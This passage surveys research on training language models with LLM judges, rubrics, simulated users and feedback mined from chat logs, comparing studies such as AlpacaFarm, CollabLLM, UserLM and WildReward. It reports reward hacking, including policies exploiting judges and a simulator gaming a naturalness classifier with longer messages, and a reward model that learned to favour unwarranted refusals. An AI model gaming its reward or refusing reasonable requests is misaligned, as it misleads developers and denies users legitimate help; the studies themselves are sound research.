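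Lee and colleagues at Google made a more direct comparison by training one reward model on annotators' choices and another on the choices of a large language model, PaLM 2 Large. They then used each reward model to train the same small policy, and human evaluators assessed the results.

| Task and measure | Before reinforcement learning | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting policy | n/a | 73% | 71% |
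| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting policy | n/a | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant, and evaluators had no clear preference when they compared the two trained policies directly. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining both kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone.

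Dubois and colleagues at Stanford wanted researchers to be able to test training methods cheaply before paying for human feedback. They created 13 simulated annotators by varying the language model and the prompt, and reversed a quarter of the simulated choices during training to imitate human inconsistency. Policies trained with human labels improved at first, then got worse as training pushed the reward model's score higher. The noisy simulation reproduced this decline, but a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt did not.

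The simulation ranked 11 systems in almost the same order as a parallel process with human labels and human evaluation (rank correlation 0.98). A thousand simulated labels cost \$6, compared with \$300 for human ones.

LLM judges can match humans' ranking of methods more easily than they can replace human labels in training. Crowdworkers preferred the starting policy's responses to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, 44 percent of the time. Training on human labels raised this to 55 percent, and training on GPT-4's labels raised it to 50 percent, about half the improvement. The five-point gap is roughly twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The policy trained on the noisy simulated labels scored 43 percent. Dubois and colleagues found that LLM labels produced less improvement than human labels, but Lee and colleagues at Google did not, possibly because their tasks were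 less varied than Dubois's instructions.

### Judges and rubrics in laboratories' own training

Since these early studies, developers have extended AI feedback from preference labels to rubric-based rewards. As Lambert explains, rubrics make reinforcement learning possible for tasks whose answers a program cannot check.

Moonshot combined the two kinds of task when it trained Kimi K2. Programs checked the model's work where they could, for instance by running tests on its code. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model ranked its own responses by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Three core rubrics covered clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective tone without undue flattery. Two more rules, meant to prevent reward hacking, barred a response from opening with a compliment to the user or the question and from explaining why it was a good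 response. Moonshot's data team wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

The critic learned the basics of judging from public and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating it on tasks with checkable answers, expecting this to improve its judgement of subjective tasks too. It is plausible that this training helps the critic judge an essay's reasoning, but less clear that it helps the critic judge the essay's charm.

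*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from another Chinese developer, goes further and describes dropping the conventional reward model that outputs a single number. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy also serves as a generative reward model, which reasons about a response using a rubric. Reinforcement learning trains it to evaluate as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports that this approach needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations. The company trains more than ten specialist models, then trains a final model to imitate them, so the judge's scores influence the released model indirectly.

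People still supplied annotations for DeepSeek's judge and wrote some of Moonshot's rubrics. Not every developer has moved toward LLM judges. Meta, for example, relies on trained annotators for its chat characters.

The practice extends beyond these companies. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that supply them with training tasks. They describe two typical automatic graders, a software test and a language model that judges against a rubric. The interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of a task. They also put the usual price of a task at \$200 to \$2,000. Running a judge costs little, but designing a task and a grader that a policy cannot cheat takes skilled work.

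LLM judges can be cheap to run. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about \$12 for 50 training steps. Researchers trained a model on about 320 prompts, each with around seven yes-or-no criteria that experts had selected. The average rubric score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. When a different judge graded new responses, the results also suggested an improvement but were inconclusive.

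Language models can also write the rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026) generated rubrics for 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and used them to train a model with 9 billion parameters. It compared the result with the same model trained on a rival generator's rubrics, scoring both on 500 other prompts with rubrics written by experts. The paper concludes that its generated rubrics provide a useful training reward. This kind of test shows whether a model's answers satisfy experts, which in health may well be the better standard, but it doesn't involve the people who asked the questions.

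### Known biases

The order of two responses can change a judge's choice, and Lee and colleagues found the problem worst in smaller models. *Reward Engine* (2026) still lists sensitivity to position and presentation as a weakness of model judges. It proposes to address this by testing a reward against counterexamples before training and leaving it unchanged while it is in use.

Judges also tend to favour long answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, choosing the best of 16 responses by predicted reward raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Crowdworkers shared this preference, so comparing the judge's choices with theirs would not have exposed the bias.

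A judge may favour text that resembles its own, but the results in *AlpacaFarm* are weak evidence of this. Its simulated annotators, which all used OpenAI models, preferred GPT-4's answers to those of Davinci003 in 79 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent for crowdworkers. However, crowdworkers choose less consistently, which pulls their results towards 50 percent. The simulated annotators also preferred an older and weaker OpenAI model less often than crowdworkers did, at 24 percent compared with 33 percent.

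Written criteria can introduce biases. Moonshot's rules penalise hedging phrases such as "I might be wrong", and its core rubrics favour a single, clear answer. The company acknowledges that Kimi K2 may overstate its certainty as a result. A policy can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues found that this happens even with judges that reason before scoring.

### What the agreement figures measure

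Lee and colleagues' judge, with their best prompts, made the same choice as human annotators in 78 percent of cases for summaries, 69 percent for helpfulness and 72 percent for harmlessness. Guessing would give 50 percent. They cite an estimate that people agree with each other on summaries 73 to 77 percent of the time. This comparison probably favors the judge, because the team tested it only on pairs where the annotator had been confident, while the human estimate appears to include close calls.

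In *AlpacaFarm*, the LLM judges agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65 percent of the time, and another crowdworker agreed with that majority 66 percent of the time. The judges were therefore about as good as a person at predicting these crowdworkers' choices. But the researchers had picked 16 crowdworkers from a pool of 34 because their choices matched the researchers' own more than 70 percent of the time. Han and colleagues' complaint that annotators represent researchers' preferences applies equally to a judge validated against those annotators.

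Dubois and colleagues also used 200 instructions that real people had typed into the team's public demo. Systems that did well on the 805 public instructions also did well on these, with an r² of 0.97. This shows that the public instructions were a good substitute for real ones. Because simulated annotators judged both sets of answers, it doesn't show whether the people who typed the 200 instructions would have agreed with those judgments.

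In July 2025, after more than 3,000 user votes, Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall on LMArena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Visitors write their own prompts, which brings the test closer to ordinary use. But they choose between the two answers on the spot, often before they could know whether either one helped. The ranking also reflects everything that went into the model, so we can't tell from it how much the critic contributed.

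Agreement is also an unreliable guide to how well a judge will work in training. Lee and colleagues' smallest judge matched annotators on 62.7 percent of summary pairs and their largest on 78 percent, but evaluators preferred the resulting policies to the starting point 68 and 71 percent of the time. The difference between the policies was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of two policies, however, the one trained on labels closer to annotators' choices did better. Liu and colleagues trained judges with and without written reasoning. The two kinds had similar agreement with a stronger reference judge, but the policies trained with them differed greatly when that reference judge assessed them.

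None of these studies asked users to rate the help they got with their own tasks. The search and planning studies described earlier come closer, but their results differ. GPT-4 predicted searchers' labels well at Bing, while a generic judge predicted users' ratings of planning conversations poorly. The task may partly explain the difference, since a search query often makes clear which page would suit it, whereas a good weekend plan depends on who is going.

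## The case for simulated users

A log records how a user reacted to the deployed model's response, but not how the same user would have reacted to a different one. This is a limitation because post-training consists largely of trying different responses. An LLM judge can score the new responses but doesn't show what the user would have written next. A simulated user can reply to any response, including one that no person has seen, and can continue the conversation for many turns.

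Suppose the policy asks what the job advertisement requires before shortening the nurse's letter. If the deployed model never asked this, no log contains the nurse's answer. A judge that scores one response at a time may well prefer a finished letter to a question, because the benefit of the question appears only in later turns. A simulated nurse can answer that the hospital wants a state licence, and the policy can then write a letter that mentions it.

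Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, also point out practical advantages: simulation is cheap, works at scale and spares people from dealing with an undertrained model. Simulated users can also repeat a conversation from the same starting point. GRPO requires this in multi-turn training because it compares several responses to the same prompt. A real person would remember the earlier conversations, which could change how they responded in later ones.

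Simulated users cost far less than human ones. Crowd workers in one study described below received \$10 per conversation. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* that their simulator costs \$0.11 per hundred usable conversations. The conversations differ in length, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap.

The argument assumes that a simulator's replies remain realistic when the policy changes. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) offers a proof that supports this for an ideal simulator. Given the conversation so far and the user's characteristics, the probability of the user's next message does not depend on which policy wrote the responses. A simulator that had captured how users respond could therefore work with any new policy. A real simulator, however, learns from conversations with particular older models,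 so it has to extrapolate when a new policy behaves very differently.

### One training episode

In the formal picture that Suh and colleagues use, the user has a goal z, and h is the conversation up to and including the user's latest message. Each turn has two steps, where ~ means "drawn from":

response a ~ policy(h)

next message u ~ user(z, h, a)

The response and the next message then join the conversation, and the policy writes its next response. At the end, a scorer returns a reward R(z, h) for the whole conversation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward and leaves the simulated user unchanged.

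Of the three, only the policy does not receive z. It can learn about the goal only from what the user writes, as in ordinary use, where people seldom state everything they want at the start. The user also determines what situation the policy faces next, so if a simulator always replies in the same tidy way, the policy practises on a narrow range of conversations.

With the settings of Suh and colleagues, an episode for the nurse would run as follows:

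1. The developer supplies the goal, which is a shorter cover letter that still meets the hospital's requirements, including the licence. Suh and colleagues had a language model summarise such goals from WildChat conversations.
2. The simulator writes the opening message. It pastes in the letter and asks for a shorter one, without mentioning the licence.
3. The policy responds, either with a letter or with a question.
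4. The simulator receives the goal, the conversation and the response, and writes the next message. It might answer the question, complain about the missing licence or overlook the fault.
5. The policy and the simulator continue in turn until the simulator ends the conversation or has written five messages. This limit covers 91 percent of WildChat conversations.
6. The scorer receives the goal and the full conversation. Here it consists of two LLM judges that each give a score from 0 to 10, and the reward is their average.
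7. The developer runs several conversations from the same goal and compares them with GRPO. If four conversations receive 8.5, 6.5, 5 and 4, the mean is 6, so training makes the policy's responses in the first two more likely.

This scorer can penalise the missing licence because it is given the goal, unlike a judge given only the nurse's request. But the goal is a written description, often produced by another model, so a high reward means that the conversation met the description, not that it pleased a person.

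### Rewarding a question for what follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used simulation to train an assistant that asks useful questions. They argue that rewarding each response separately encourages a model to answer immediately, even when the request is unclear. In their method, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation from each candidate response. The reward for the response depends on how those continuations turn out:

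reward = average of R(conversation so far + response + simulated continuation)

R combines success at the task, a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, and a penalty for length. The team simulated only a few turns ahead to limit computation, and found that two turns gave a good balance between computing time and benefit.

In one example, a simulated user asked for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One response supplied the code at once, with steps the user had not requested, such as removing common words. Another asked which options the user wanted. A reward for immediate helpfulness scored the code higher. A reward for task success gave both responses zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The look-ahead reward scored the question clearly higher, and the question led to a function that passed every test.

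Meta's training on hearts had the opposite effect, roughly halving the number of follow-up questions.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way. In simulated conversations about difficult maths problems, its best version reached the right answer 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent when the same model was only prompted to ask clarifying questions. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 percent before training. But it also asked too often, seeking clarification on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent.

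The team then tested the assistant on 201 crowd workers. Each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns, and rated the experience. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent. Its users spent 10.4 percent less time than those using the untrained Llama model, and 15.6 percent less than those using a version that was only prompted to ask questions and often asked unnecessary ones. Some participants complained that CollabLLM, too, made them repeat information.

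This is good evidence that training with a simulated user can help real users, because the participants rated their own conversations. However, they were paid to write on topics from a list, so they had less at stake than someone applying for a job. Neither of the other assistants had comparable training, so the study shows that the whole method worked, but not how much of the gain came from the simulated user.

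### From agendas to predicted satisfaction

Simulated users are older than today's chat assistants. Researchers first built them for task-oriented dialogue systems, such as those that book restaurants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early simulators followed rules. The simulated user had a goal and an agenda of things still to do, such as naming a cuisine and then asking for a phone number. Later simulators used neural networks, and more recent ones prompt a language model to play the user. *ARGUS* (2026) still uses agendas. It trains small language models to follow one and scores them at each step, since a simulator scored only on the outcome could complete the task while ignoring the user's constraints.

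In *Unlocking the Potential of User Feedback*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT in effect as an LLM judge, though they called it a user simulator. ChatGPT did not write the user's messages. It was instructed to read a dialogue and a booking system's response, then predict how satisfied the user would be. The team used this prediction, minus a KL penalty, as the reward in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy.

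Training on this reward brought the system's responses closer to the reference answers. Five annotators also gave the responses an average satisfaction score of 4.25 out of 5, compared with 4.07 and 4.09 for two rival systems. The annotators did not rate the same system without ChatGPT's feedback, so their scores don't show that the feedback caused the difference. With a few examples in the prompt, ChatGPT's predictions matched human ratings 78 percent of the time on one dataset, but about 90 percent of those ratings were 3, so always predicting 3 would probably have done better.

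### Building a simulated user

The simplest simulator is an assistant model instructed to act as a user. Suh and colleagues' basic prompt describes the role, gives the goal and discourages too much detail. This approach is appealing in large part because it requires no user data.

However, assistant models have trouble staying in the role of a user. Naous and colleagues had simulated users ask an assistant a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in its role only 39 percent of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question.

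A developer can vary a prompted simulator by giving it a persona. Suh and colleagues drew persona descriptions at random from a pool, including one of an impatient user who expects fast answers. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) instead bases the description on a real conversation. A model describes the user, a simulator uses the description to hold a new conversation, and the researchers compare the simulated user's behaviour with the original user's. They trained a small model to write descriptions that make the simulated user behave more like the original.

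Naous and colleagues took a different approach and trained a model specifically to be the user. They call it UserLM. Ordinary post-training teaches a model to write the assistant's side of a conversation, and UserLM learns to write the other side. The team took WildChat logs and had GPT-4o summarise each user's goal. A conversation with two user messages then provides three training examples:

- Given the goal, write the first message.
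- Given the goal and the conversation so far, write the second message.
- Given the goal and the complete conversation, produce a marker that ends it.

In this way, 343,951 conversations yielded just over a million examples. Developers needed a goal to direct the simulator to a particular task, but the goal had to be fairly general because the simulator repeated a fully detailed one. UserLM also predicted real users' messages better when the team started from a Llama base model than from one already trained as an assistant.

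UserLM sometimes adds requirements that are not in the goal, such as a name for a function. A simulated nurse of this kind might mention a licence without being told to, but only as a guess based on patterns in the logs.

This kind of simulator needs a large collection of real conversations, so it is also a way of using logs. The data may be worth having, because Suh and colleagues found in a test with people that an assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator did better than one trained with a prompted simulator.

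Fine-tuned simulators have their own weakness, which is that they tend to wander from the goal or leave too early. Gul and colleagues tried to correct this in UserLM-2.0 by applying reinforcement learning to the simulator itself:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies the goal, repeats an earlier message or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the goal's parts that the simulator has conveyed. Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier labels the messages as a real user's, and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation once it has conveyed everything, and subtracts 0.2 if it ends the conversation sooner. For example, a simulator that conveys four of five requirements, is classified as a real user and then ends the conversation gets 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6.

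Reward hacking affects simulators as well as assistants. When trained against a fixed classifier, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. The team therefore retrained the classifier every 25 steps on new simulated conversations alongside real ones. Even so, only 46 percent of UserLM-2.0's conversations met the team's standard for usability, compared with 80 percent of real conversations.

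### Imitating a particular person

UserLM imitates users in general. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Turing-RL, a method for training a simulator to pass as a particular person. The simulator receives some of that person's earlier conversations, a persona summarised from them, and the current conversation.

They object to training a simulator to reproduce the exact message a person wrote, because the same person could reasonably have written many others. Turing-RL instead shows an LLM judge the real message and a simulated one. The judge gives a score s from 1, if the real message seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is:

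r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4, meaning the judge cannot tell, gives a reward of 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all give 0.67. The team capped the reward at 0.67 because a message that seems more human than a real one may be exploiting the judge, which happened in early experiments.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on chat conversations and another on Reddit discussions, then recruited 360 people to test them. Participants read some of a user's earlier messages, then guessed which of two new messages the user had written and which was simulated. The table shows how often they mistook the simulated message for the user's. Each figure is based on 600 choices.

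| Training of the simulator | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on users' messages | 49% | 41% |
| Fine-tuning, then a reward for similarity to the real message | 50% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning, then Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

Participants would choose a perfect imitation over the real message 50 percent of the time. On Reddit, Turing-RL reached that level, but so did the simulator trained with the reward for similarity. On chat, participants chose Turing-RL's messages more often than the real ones. Wang and colleagues count this as their best result, but by the reasoning behind their own cap, the simulator may be writing what people expect a user to sound like. The participants were also fairly poor judges, and in most conditions Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the real message at least as accurately as they did.

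The test covered single messages, not whole conversations, and the team did not use the simulator to train an assistant. They warn that a model built to pass as a specific person could help someone commit fraud, and they recommend watermarks and better detectors.

### Simulators that also give feedback

In most of these systems, the simulated user writes messages and something else scores the assistant. But a user's opinion doesn't always appear in the next message. Someone who notices that an answer is incomplete may rephrase the request without mentioning the problem.

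*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues at Meta, 2026) trained a simulator partly on conversations in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the response. The simulator writes a private thought before each public message. The team also trained it to show 13 behaviours found in real conversations, such as hiding its criteria for judging an answer or gradually changing what it asks for.

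The private thoughts are then used to train the assistant. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the simulated user's thought and next message, and writes a short note on how the assistant could have responded better. In the nurse's case, the coaching model might write that the assistant should have asked about requirements before cutting anything. Given this note, a copy of the assistant recalculates the probability of each word in the original response, and words that become more likely get more weight in training. Coaching raised the assistant's average score from 29.5 to 31.1 across nine other simulated users, but the team did not test the assistant with people.

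*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google Research, uses the simulator itself to produce the reward. The researchers gave WildChat logs to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which inferred the user's state of mind before each follow-up message. This state included a private thought, a rating of the response from 1 to 5 and whether the user was criticising or praising it. They then trained Gemma 3 models to write this state before each message. When such a simulator talks to an assistant in training, its rating can serve as the reward without a separate judge.

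The method resembles Peng and colleagues' log-trained reward model, except that the simulator also continues the conversation. Its ratings come from Gemini's analysis of the logs rather than from users' own ratings.

The team compared the two sources of reward by training a small assistant, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, in three-turn conversations. The external judge had 14 billion parameters and each simulator had 4 billion. The last column gives the estimated number of arithmetic operations in training.

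| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Satisfaction | Compute (× 10^19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (assistant before training) | n/a | 28.8% | n/a |
| Prompted | External judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Prompted | Simulator's own rating | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Fine-tuned on messages only | External judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| Trained with inferred states | External judge | 41.08% | 5.48 |
| Trained with inferred states | Simulator's own rating | 41.44% | 2.45 |

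"Satisfaction" here means the share of task requirements that the trained assistants met, not whether users were satisfied. The assistants answered 1,024 tasks from WildBench, a benchmark based on WildChat, and Gemini checked each answer against a list of requirements written for that task. Gemini had also supplied the states used to train the simulators, so any quirks in its judgement could have favoured assistants trained with those simulators.

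When the simulator was trained on inferred states, its own rating worked as well as the external judge. The gap of 0.36 points is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same assistant. Using the simulator's rating took 55 percent less compute. A smaller judge would also save compute, but satisfaction reached only 34.8 percent when the team tried one with 3 billion parameters.

Training on inferred states seems to have mattered less. A prompted simulator of the same size, which just gave a rating with each message, came within a point of the best result and used the least compute. Naous and colleagues found that the trained simulator's ratings agreed better with real people's, but this improvement made little difference to the assistant on this benchmark.

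## Whether the feedback in conversation logs can be used

Log-trained reward models and simulators such as UserLM learn from records of real conversations. A common objection is that users' reactions in these records are too sparse, noisy and skewed to be very useful. Most users move on to their next request without comment. Those who do comment may be mistaken or trying to misuse the model, and dissatisfied users comment more often than satisfied ones.

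### How much feedback there is

Estimates of how often users give feedback differ widely, even for the same logs. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It labelled 82 percent neutral, 17 percent negative and 1 percent positive. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to check WildChat for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as gratitude or a request for revision, and found at least one in 12.8 percent of conversations with more than one turn. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi) labelled 109 conversations by hand, drawn from WildChat and a second collection, LMSYS, and found feedback in more than half of the user messages in later turns.

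Much of the difference comes from how the studies define feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification as feedback, while Peng and colleagues told their labelling model to choose "neutral" unless there was strong evidence of an attitude. More messages count as feedback under the broad definition, but models have trouble applying it. GPT-4o-mini found only 36 percent of the feedback that the human annotators had marked, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained none.

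Some of the feedback would also teach a model the wrong thing. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the examples they read included users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Complaints would mislead a model too, because users often object to correct refusals.

The feedback is also more often negative than positive. Shi and colleagues found signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and signs of satisfaction in only 5,447. This is probably because happy users saw no need to say so, but it could also mean that users were mostly unhappy with ChatGPT.

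### An early failure with star ratings

People worried about noise in user feedback before chat assistants existed. eBay used to show Spanish-speaking shoppers machine translations of English product titles and let them rate the translations from one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues tried to train a translation model on 148,000 of these ratings in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018).

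Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the same translations, and their scores had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers gave one translated title for bush beans an average of 1 star, and the experts gave it 4.66. The team suspected that shoppers were sometimes rating the product, its picture or the purchase. The experts also barely agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.12), so stars may be a poor way to rate short strings of keywords.

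The team trained one model on the real ratings and, as a control, another on the same ratings shuffled at random. Both scored 28.19 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 28.38 for the starting model. The team then stopped using the ratings as a reward and trained the model to imitate only the translations that had received five stars. This raised BLEU to 34.35, but imitating a random sample of translations of the same size raised it to 34.16. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from seeing product titles rather than from the ratings.

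Shoppers' searches were more useful than their star ratings, because developers can see from a query which word the shopper wanted, while a rating may reflect something other than the translation. When someone typed a query in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the model for using the shopper's own words. A person who searches for a "candado" (a padlock) presumably wants to see that word in the title rather than the synonym "cerradura". With this reward, the model scored 68.1 percent on a measure of how well titles matched queries, up from 63.2 percent for the best model trained on the same logs without it. BLEU barely changed.

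### Turning follow-up messages into labels

Peng and colleagues addressed all three parts of the objection when they built the WildReward dataset and reward models. They began with a version of WildChat containing 4.8 million conversations, kept those in English and Chinese, and removed requests that needed images, tools or outside documents. Then gpt-oss-120b read each follow-up message and assigned one of five levels:

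- Explicit rejection, where the user criticises the response or shows frustration (score 1).
- Error correction, where the user points out a mistake or a missed requirement (score 2).
- Neutral ambiguity, where the message shows no clear attitude (no score).
- Positive engagement, where the user builds on the response with evident interest (score 3).
- Explicit satisfaction, where the user gives thanks or says the problem is solved (score 4).

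To make positive feedback less scarce, the team relabelled neutral messages as positive if they came within two turns of a message with positive feedback and were similar to it in meaning. They reasoned that someone who is pleased at one point in a discussion is probably also pleased with the answers just before and after it. They checked 20 cases, and 90 percent fitted this assumption. The relabelling added 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29 percent.

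To reduce noise, the team had gpt-oss-120b review complaints that followed a refusal. If the request was harmful, the refusal was right and the complaint should not count against it. This corrected 572 labels. The team then discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left 186,000 examples.

These figures imply that about 55,000 of the examples, or 30 percent, are positive. In the first sample of 10,000, only about 6 percent of the messages with any feedback were positive. The increase probably comes from the new "positive engagement" level, the relabelled neutral messages, and the rule that lets the labelling model use its own assessment of a response when the user's message is unclear. The dataset is better balanced as a result, but many of its positive labels are inferred rather than based on anything the user said.

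### Predicting an ordered level

The four remaining levels have an order, and the training objective uses it. For each response, the reward model estimates three probabilities: that the label y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss adds up the errors on these three yes-or-no questions, where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

loss = −Σ [1(y > k) × ln P(y > k) + 1(y ≤ k) × ln(1 − P(y > k))], for k from 1 to 3

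The reward is the expected level:

reward = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

Suppose the model is given the nurse's request and the shortened letter, and estimates probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 that the label is above 1, 2 and 3. The reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.7, a little below 3, the label for positive engagement. In the log, the nurse complained about the missing licence, which gives a label of 2. That is above 1 but not above 2 or 3, so the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.4 − ln 0.8, or 0.105 + 0.916 + 0.223 = 1.244. Most of the loss comes from the middle term, because the model gave a positive reaction a probability of 0.6, and training will mainly lower that estimate.

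The reward formula adds one point for each level, which spaces the levels equally, although the loss does not require this. Turning a rejection into a correction therefore raises the reward as much as turning interest into thanks, and a developer who thinks the first change matters more would have to reweight the terms.

Developers can compare WildReward's rewards across conversations because each reward is meaningful on its own, unlike a Bradley–Terry score. Peng and colleagues tested this on 948 held-out WildChat examples by checking how often a response with positive feedback scored higher than an unrelated response with negative feedback. WildReward did clearly better than the conventional reward models.

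The same pipeline labelled both WildReward's training data and its test data. A reward model trained to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's interpretation of users should do well on a test labelled with that same interpretation. Two of the researchers checked the negative examples by hand and removed any that at least one of them thought reflected personal taste. This made the labels cleaner, but it also removed the cases where only the user could have known what was wrong. The test therefore can't measure how well WildReward predicts what users themselves would say.

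### How WildReward compares with conventional reward models

Standard benchmarks are a more independent test. Most give the reward model two responses to a prompt and measure how often it scores the better one higher. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter WildReward with eight conventional reward models, two of which have 70 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | WildReward | Best conventional model | Conventional models ahead of WildReward |
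|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% | 7 of 8 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% | 5 of 8 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% | 1 of 8 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% | none |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% | 4 of 8 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% | none |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% | 3 of 8 |

WildReward's clearest lead is on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can choose the correct response when length and style favour the wrong one. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. Meta's heart classifier, by contrast, was poor at recognising factual responses. It makes sense that models would learn different things from the two signals, since people leave hearts for warmth and write corrections when something is wrong.

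WildReward's lead may have other explanations. It starts from Qwen3, a newer family of models than those behind the eight competitors, and the comparison doesn't include a Qwen3 model trained on ordinary preference pairs. Some of its skill with facts may also come from gpt-oss-120b, which was given each response when it labelled the user's message. WildReward is only average on the benchmark for predicting human preferences, where training on user data might have been expected to help most.

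WildReward's choice between two responses is more reliable when their scores are further apart. Its accuracy on the normal RM-Bench set was 78 percent overall and 87 percent on pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2, which made up about half the set. A developer could use WildReward for the pairs with a large gap and send the rest to a stronger judge, though the paper did not test this.

### The effect of 572 labels

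To measure the effect of the 572 corrections, the team retrained the 4-billion-parameter version without them. RM-Bench has one set of safety questions with harmful requests, where the reward model should prefer a refusal, and another with harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer.

| Training data | Prefers refusal of a harmful request | Prefers help with a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
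| Full dataset | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the corrected refusals | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the relabelled neutral messages | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

The corrections cover 0.3 percent of the data, yet accuracy on harmful requests falls by 62 points without them. One likely reason is that the logs contain few refusals. Liu, Zhang and Choi found refusals in under 1 percent of the WildChat responses they sampled. At that rate, a dataset of this size would contain fewer than 1,900, and the 572 corrections would be a large part of the reward model's training data on refusals.

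The corrections also lower accuracy on harmless requests, from 97 to 72 percent. The reward model seems to have learned to favour refusals in general, including unwarranted ones. A policy trained on it might turn down reasonable requests, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose. Average accuracy over the two sets is still higher with the corrections (81 percent, against 63 without them).

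The relabelled neutral messages also change the results on harmful requests by 22 points, which is surprising because they have no obvious connection with refusals. Each row appears to come from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Developers who use logs would be wise to test safety separately after every change to the data, or to train a separate safety reward, as Meta did.

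### More users, and fresh responses

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the number of people giving feedback matters. They built pairs of datasets of the same size, one with ten times as many users as the other. The reward model trained on more users did better at every dataset size, which agrees with what Jin and colleagues found for their own method. More users probably also means more varied requests, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Either way, a developer collecting a fixed amount of data would do better to get it from more people.

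Finally, the team used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. In the offline version, the starting model wrote four responses to each prompt, and WildReward chose the best and worst before training began. In the online version, the policy wrote eight new responses to each prompt during training, so WildReward always scored the current policy's responses. ArmoRM is a conventional reward model of the same size.

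| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1 | 55.7 | 49.6 | 58.1 |
| Offline, WildReward | 33.8 | 55.4 | 48.6 | 58.6 |
| Online, ArmoRM | 37.9 | 57.7 | 49.4 | 60.4 |
| Online, WildReward | 41.3 | 63.5 | 51.6 | 62.6 |

Offline training hardly helped. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the policy moving away from the fixed responses as it trains. But online training also had twice as many responses to choose from, which makes the best and worst easier to tell apart, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from using fresh responses.

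The online result is a good argument for turning logs into a reward model, but the largest gains are on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The gains in mathematics are easier to trust because the answers can be checked, but they are only two points on MATH-500 and about four on an easier set. No real users tried the trained policy, so it is unknown whether they would prefer it.

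### When the complaint made training worse

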